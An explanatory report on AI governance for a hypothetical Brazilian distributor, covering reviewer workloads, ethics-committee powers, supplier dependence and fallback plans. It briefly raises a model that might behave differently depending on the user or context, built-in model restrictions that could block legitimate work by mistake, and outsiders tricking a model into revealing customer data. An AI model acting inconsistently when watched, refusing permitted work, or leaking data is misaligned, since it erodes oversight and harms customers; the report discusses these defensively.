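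A named reviewer is only useful if they have time to review. Suppose the distributor requires a lawyer to sign 60 AI-drafted contracts in an eight-hour day. She has eight minutes for each, and her approval may mean as little as that of a clerk who confirms every credit refusal. If the company wants her to answer for the contracts, it has to limit how many it sends her and let her refuse to sign.

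## Organising AI governance in a company, suppliers included

The distributor's managers now want an AI agent that assigns warehouse shifts and flags workers who pick orders slowly. It would run on a model rented from an American supplier. Someone at the company has to be able to refuse the project or halt it later, and someone has to plan for changes to the supplier's terms.

### What Taurion recommends and what he leaves open

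Taurion's advice on governance is mostly technical. In his July 2026 essays for iMasters, he recommends continuous monitoring and a common platform for agents. Research for this report found no essay in which he says who should approve a project, or what the board, the head of IT and an ethics committee should each do. His NeoFeed column on winning chief executives' support comes closest.

A common platform could also help a committee, though this is an inference from his advice. If every agent at the distributor must use the platform to reach company data, the head of IT has a full list of agents and can cut one off in minutes. The committee may not hear of the shift agent until a worker complains if departments build agents on their own accounts.

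The summary of another of his NeoFeed columns, from February 2022, cites estimates that 80% of machine-learning projects never get past the prototype stage. At that rate, only ten of 50 prototypes at the distributor would go further. A committee that spent 20 hours reviewing each of the 50 would need 1,000 hours. If it screened each one for an hour and fully reviewed only the ten that teams want to launch, it would need 250. But the estimates predate ChatGPT, and an agent that a department builds in an afternoon may go straight into use, so the screening has to happen before an agent is given access to real data.

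### Two Brazilian guides

The MPT (Ministério Público do Trabalho), Brazil's labour prosecution service, has published a manual on AI ethics committees. It covers internal and external audits, feedback from all sides and periodic review of the statute that sets out the committee's powers. The MPT can investigate and sue employers, so a company with a shift agent has reason to read the manual, even though it is not a law.

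The manual's legal basis is unusual for a text on AI ethics because the MPT relies on International Labour Organization conventions on safety at work, union freedom and collective bargaining, as well as the Constitution. For the distributor, this makes the shift agent a question of health and safety as well as fairness, since the agent could set a pace that injures people even if it treats every group alike.

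The manual also draws on the section on companies' responsibilities in the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights. Under those principles, a company should try to prevent harm directly linked to its products or services through its business relationships, which would include a model supplier. If it can't influence a supplier that causes harm, it should consider ending the relationship. According to the UN commentary, this is hardest when the supplier provides something essential that the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. Dependence on one supplier can therefore weaken a company's ethics policy as well as its bargaining position.

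Microsoft (2024) published a guide for board directors with the consulting firm Accenture and the Brazilian Institute of Corporate Governance (IBGC). It covers AI governance and risk, capital allocation, and cybersecurity separately, distinguishes the board's role from management's in each, and gives directors questions to ask. At the distributor, the board might decide how much risk to accept in systems that manage staff, while management chooses the tests for the shift agent.

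Both guides recommend oversight from outside the project team, and both are more specific than Taurion about who provides it. The MPT guide has more detail on how to keep a committee itself in check, and Microsoft's on what directors should ask. Taurion is stronger on the engineering that lets anyone see what an agent is doing. A company could use all three, bearing in mind that Microsoft and Accenture sell AI services. Directors would do well to add a question about how the company would leave its main supplier.

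### What a committee needs to stop a project

The law firm CCA notes that companies' ethics committees take different forms and have varying powers. It considers them especially important in large companies and those that work with high-risk AI. TozziniFreire, a Brazilian law firm, recommends a multidisciplinary committee to analyse, approve and lead the adoption of AI tools. Such a committee could presumably also reject tools, but since it would be responsible for leading adoption, each rejection may look like a failure.

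A company can override a committee that only advises, as Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, did in 2022. Its AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The members did have some influence, but only by resigning and embarrassing the company in public.

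The distributor's committee would need a stronger position from the start. It should review the shift agent before the company signs a contract or promises savings to shareholders, because after that a refusal costs money. Nothing should launch without the committee's explicit approval, because if silence counts as consent, a busy committee will approve most things by default. The board may overrule the committee, but only in writing and with reasons, so that a director's name is on the decision.

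Members also need to be able to say no without risking their jobs. Brazilian law already protects workers elected to a company's accident-prevention committee (CIPA), who can't be dismissed arbitrarily from the time they register as candidates until a year after their term ends. No such law covers AI ethics committees, but the distributor could write similar protection into the committee's statute and reserve a seat for a warehouse worker.

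Before launch, the committee needs to agree on the limits at which it would suspend the agent. For example, it might do so if injuries rise by a fifth over the previous year's level, or if supervisors overturn more than one in ten of the agent's warnings about slow workers. Agreeing on this early spares the committee an argument about what counts as serious when the agent is already saving money.

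Even a committee with all these powers will hesitate to stop the agent if nobody can draw up the shifts without it. The distributor therefore needs a working alternative, which it would also need if the supplier cut off access.

### How far Brazilian boards have got

AI has spread quickly in Brazilian industry. IBGE, the national statistics agency, found that 41.9% of industrial companies with at least 100 employees (4,261 of roughly 10,200) used AI in 2024, up from 16.9% in 2022.

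Spencer Stuart (2026), a firm that recruits executives and directors, concluded from interviews that Brazilian boards were still at an early stage on technology and AI. The interviewees saw technology as transformative, but thought that management had to develop new skills and that boards needed to follow the subject with discipline. The interviews can't show how many companies have a committee or whether one has ever stopped a project, and the firm has a commercial interest in boards that want new skills. Even so, the finding is believable given how fast companies took up AI, and it suggests that the distributor's directors may need training before they can use the questions in the Microsoft guide.

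### Taurion on suppliers that change the rules

Taurion discusses suppliers in his iMasters essay of 22 June 2026, where he writes that Anthropic introduced versions of its models with new restrictions. He finds limits on hacking and biotechnology easy to understand. He thinks the situation changes when limits extend to research and development, including work on systems that might compete with the supplier's own.

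Taurion points out that much of AI's progress came from relatively open research. He argues that when the companies that provide the infrastructure start to restrict research, safety, governance and strategic control become much harder to tell apart. He also mentions a debate about whether a model might behave differently depending on who uses it or in what context, and concludes from it that, as models become critical infrastructure, stability and predictability matter as much as performance.

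Anthropic's documents support part of this account. Its commercial terms bar customers from using its services to build a competing product or train competing models without its approval. The terms had similar wording in 2024, so the ban was not new in June 2026. Taurion, however, describes a restriction in the models themselves, which could also block legitimate work by mistake. He doesn't name the versions or quote the restrictions, and that part of his account remains unconfirmed.

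It may help to ask whom each limit protects. A ban on help with biological weapons protects the public, while a ban on training rival models protects the supplier's revenue, though it may have other purposes too. The second kind can affect companies that don't plan to compete. Suppose the distributor saves 50,000 of Claude's answers and uses them to train its own small model to read orders. It sells groceries, so it probably isn't a competitor, but its lawyers should settle that question before the company relies on the model as a backup.

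Commercial rivalry has already led one AI supplier to cut a customer's access. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, with less than five days' notice according to Windsurf's chief executive. Anthropic restored access after the OpenAI deal fell through and another company bought Windsurf. Few distributors will become takeover targets for an AI company, but they could be in the position of Windsurf's customers, who had no say in the matter.

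A company can want too much stability from a supplier's model. If the supplier finds that outsiders can trick the model into revealing customers' data, the distributor needs a fix that day, even if the fix changes some answers. The distributor can reasonably ask for notice of planned changes and a prompt explanation of urgent ones.

### When governments control access

For the second half of his argument, Taurion writes in iMasters that recent US government moves treat advanced AI as a matter of national security and bring it closer to technologies under export control. He doesn't name the measures, so readers can't judge how far they would affect a Brazilian company.

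A case from India shows that the risk is real, although the rules involved were European. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on Nayara. The company's contract with Microsoft did not prevent the interruption. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data despite paying for its licences. It went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

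Taurion thinks Brazil's debate focuses too much on regulating AI and too little on keeping access to it. He acknowledges the country's 2021 national strategy and a later plan to invest about R$23 billion, but doubts that it can carry them out. In 2024, Microsoft alone announced that it would spend R$14.7 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure in Brazil over three years. Such spending puts more computers in the country, but a foreign company owns them. Taurion does not think Brazil has to build a rival to GPT, Claude or Gemini.

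### Do downloadable models solve the problem?

However, companies can download capable models and run them on their own machines. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 117 billion adjustable numbers. Most of them take up about half a byte each, so the model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Once the distributor has a copy, the supplier can't withdraw it, raise its price or change its behaviour.

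Taurion replies in iMasters that dependence remains significant even as open models spread, because companies still need advanced chips, data centres, energy, skilled people and large amounts of data. A few countries and companies control much of this. Kaufman (2025) supports his point about data centres, putting the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about 63% of the global cloud market and writing that processing data costs more in Brazil than anywhere else. If the distributor runs its downloaded model on Amazon's servers in São Paulo, it still depends on an American supplier, though a different one.

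His reply is less convincing on energy. Slides from a hearing on Brazil's AI bill, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Audiência Pública PL2338* (2025), describe the country's electricity as abundant and 89% renewable, and present this as a reason to build data centres there.

The reply also applies better to a country than to a single company. A country that wants to train frontier models needs a steady supply of new chips. The distributor only needs to read orders and draw up shifts, and a processor it already owns will keep working if Washington restricts exports next year. It would have trouble replacing or adding processors and would need staff who can maintain the system. A downloaded model can therefore get the distributor through a crisis, although the model may fall behind those that competitors rent.

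The distributor already owns much of what it needs to protect. Lázaro, Sano and Mantovani (2026), in *A soberania de IA*, acknowledge that much of the AI Brazil uses is based abroad, but argue that most of AI's value arises when a model takes in local rules and a company's historical data. If the distributor keeps its tax rules, past orders and test questions in formats that any model can use, it can take them to a new supplier.

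### Contracts and fallback plans

Taurion's June argument is about strategy, and the practical steps below are inferences from it.

| What Taurion argues | What a company could do |
|---|---|
| Suppliers may restrict uses that compete with them | Check each planned use against the supplier's terms, including any plan to train a model on its answers |
| A model might behave differently depending on the user or context | Put the same test questions to it every week from the company's own account |
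| Government decisions may change access quickly | Keep a second model outside the first supplier's control, and preferably outside its country's |
| A few companies control chips and data centres | Find out whose cloud and hardware the backup needs |

A contract can cover notice of changes, the right to stay on a fixed version for a time, and the return of the company's data. If workers' personal data goes abroad, the contract must also meet the LGPD's rules on international transfers. But a medium-sized distributor will usually have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, and compensation months later won't get this week's orders out, so the fallback plan matters more than the contract.

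Anthropic has promised in its documentation to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. If the distributor needs three weeks to choose a replacement, four to adapt and test it, and three for the ethics committee's review, the switch takes 70 days, ten more than the minimum notice. If the committee approves a second model in advance, most of the work is already done when the notice arrives.

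The backup doesn't have to be as good as the main model. Suppose the distributor receives 1,000 orders a day, and the rented model misreads 2% of them while a smaller downloaded model misreads 5%. Switching to the smaller model would raise errors from 20 a day to 50. If a stock check catches them and the staff can correct 60 a day, the smaller model is good enough. In a December rush of 1,500 orders a day, it would make 75 errors, and the company would need extra people or have to delay some deliveries.

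Two suppliers may also fail at the same time. If each is unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. But if half of each one's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, both will be down at once for about 44 hours a year. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted online services around the world for much of a day.

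The distributor should also rehearse. One morning every three months, it could switch off the rented model, read orders with the backup and have supervisors draw up the shifts by hand. The supervisors would stay in practice, and the ethics committee would learn whether the company could manage without the shift agent.
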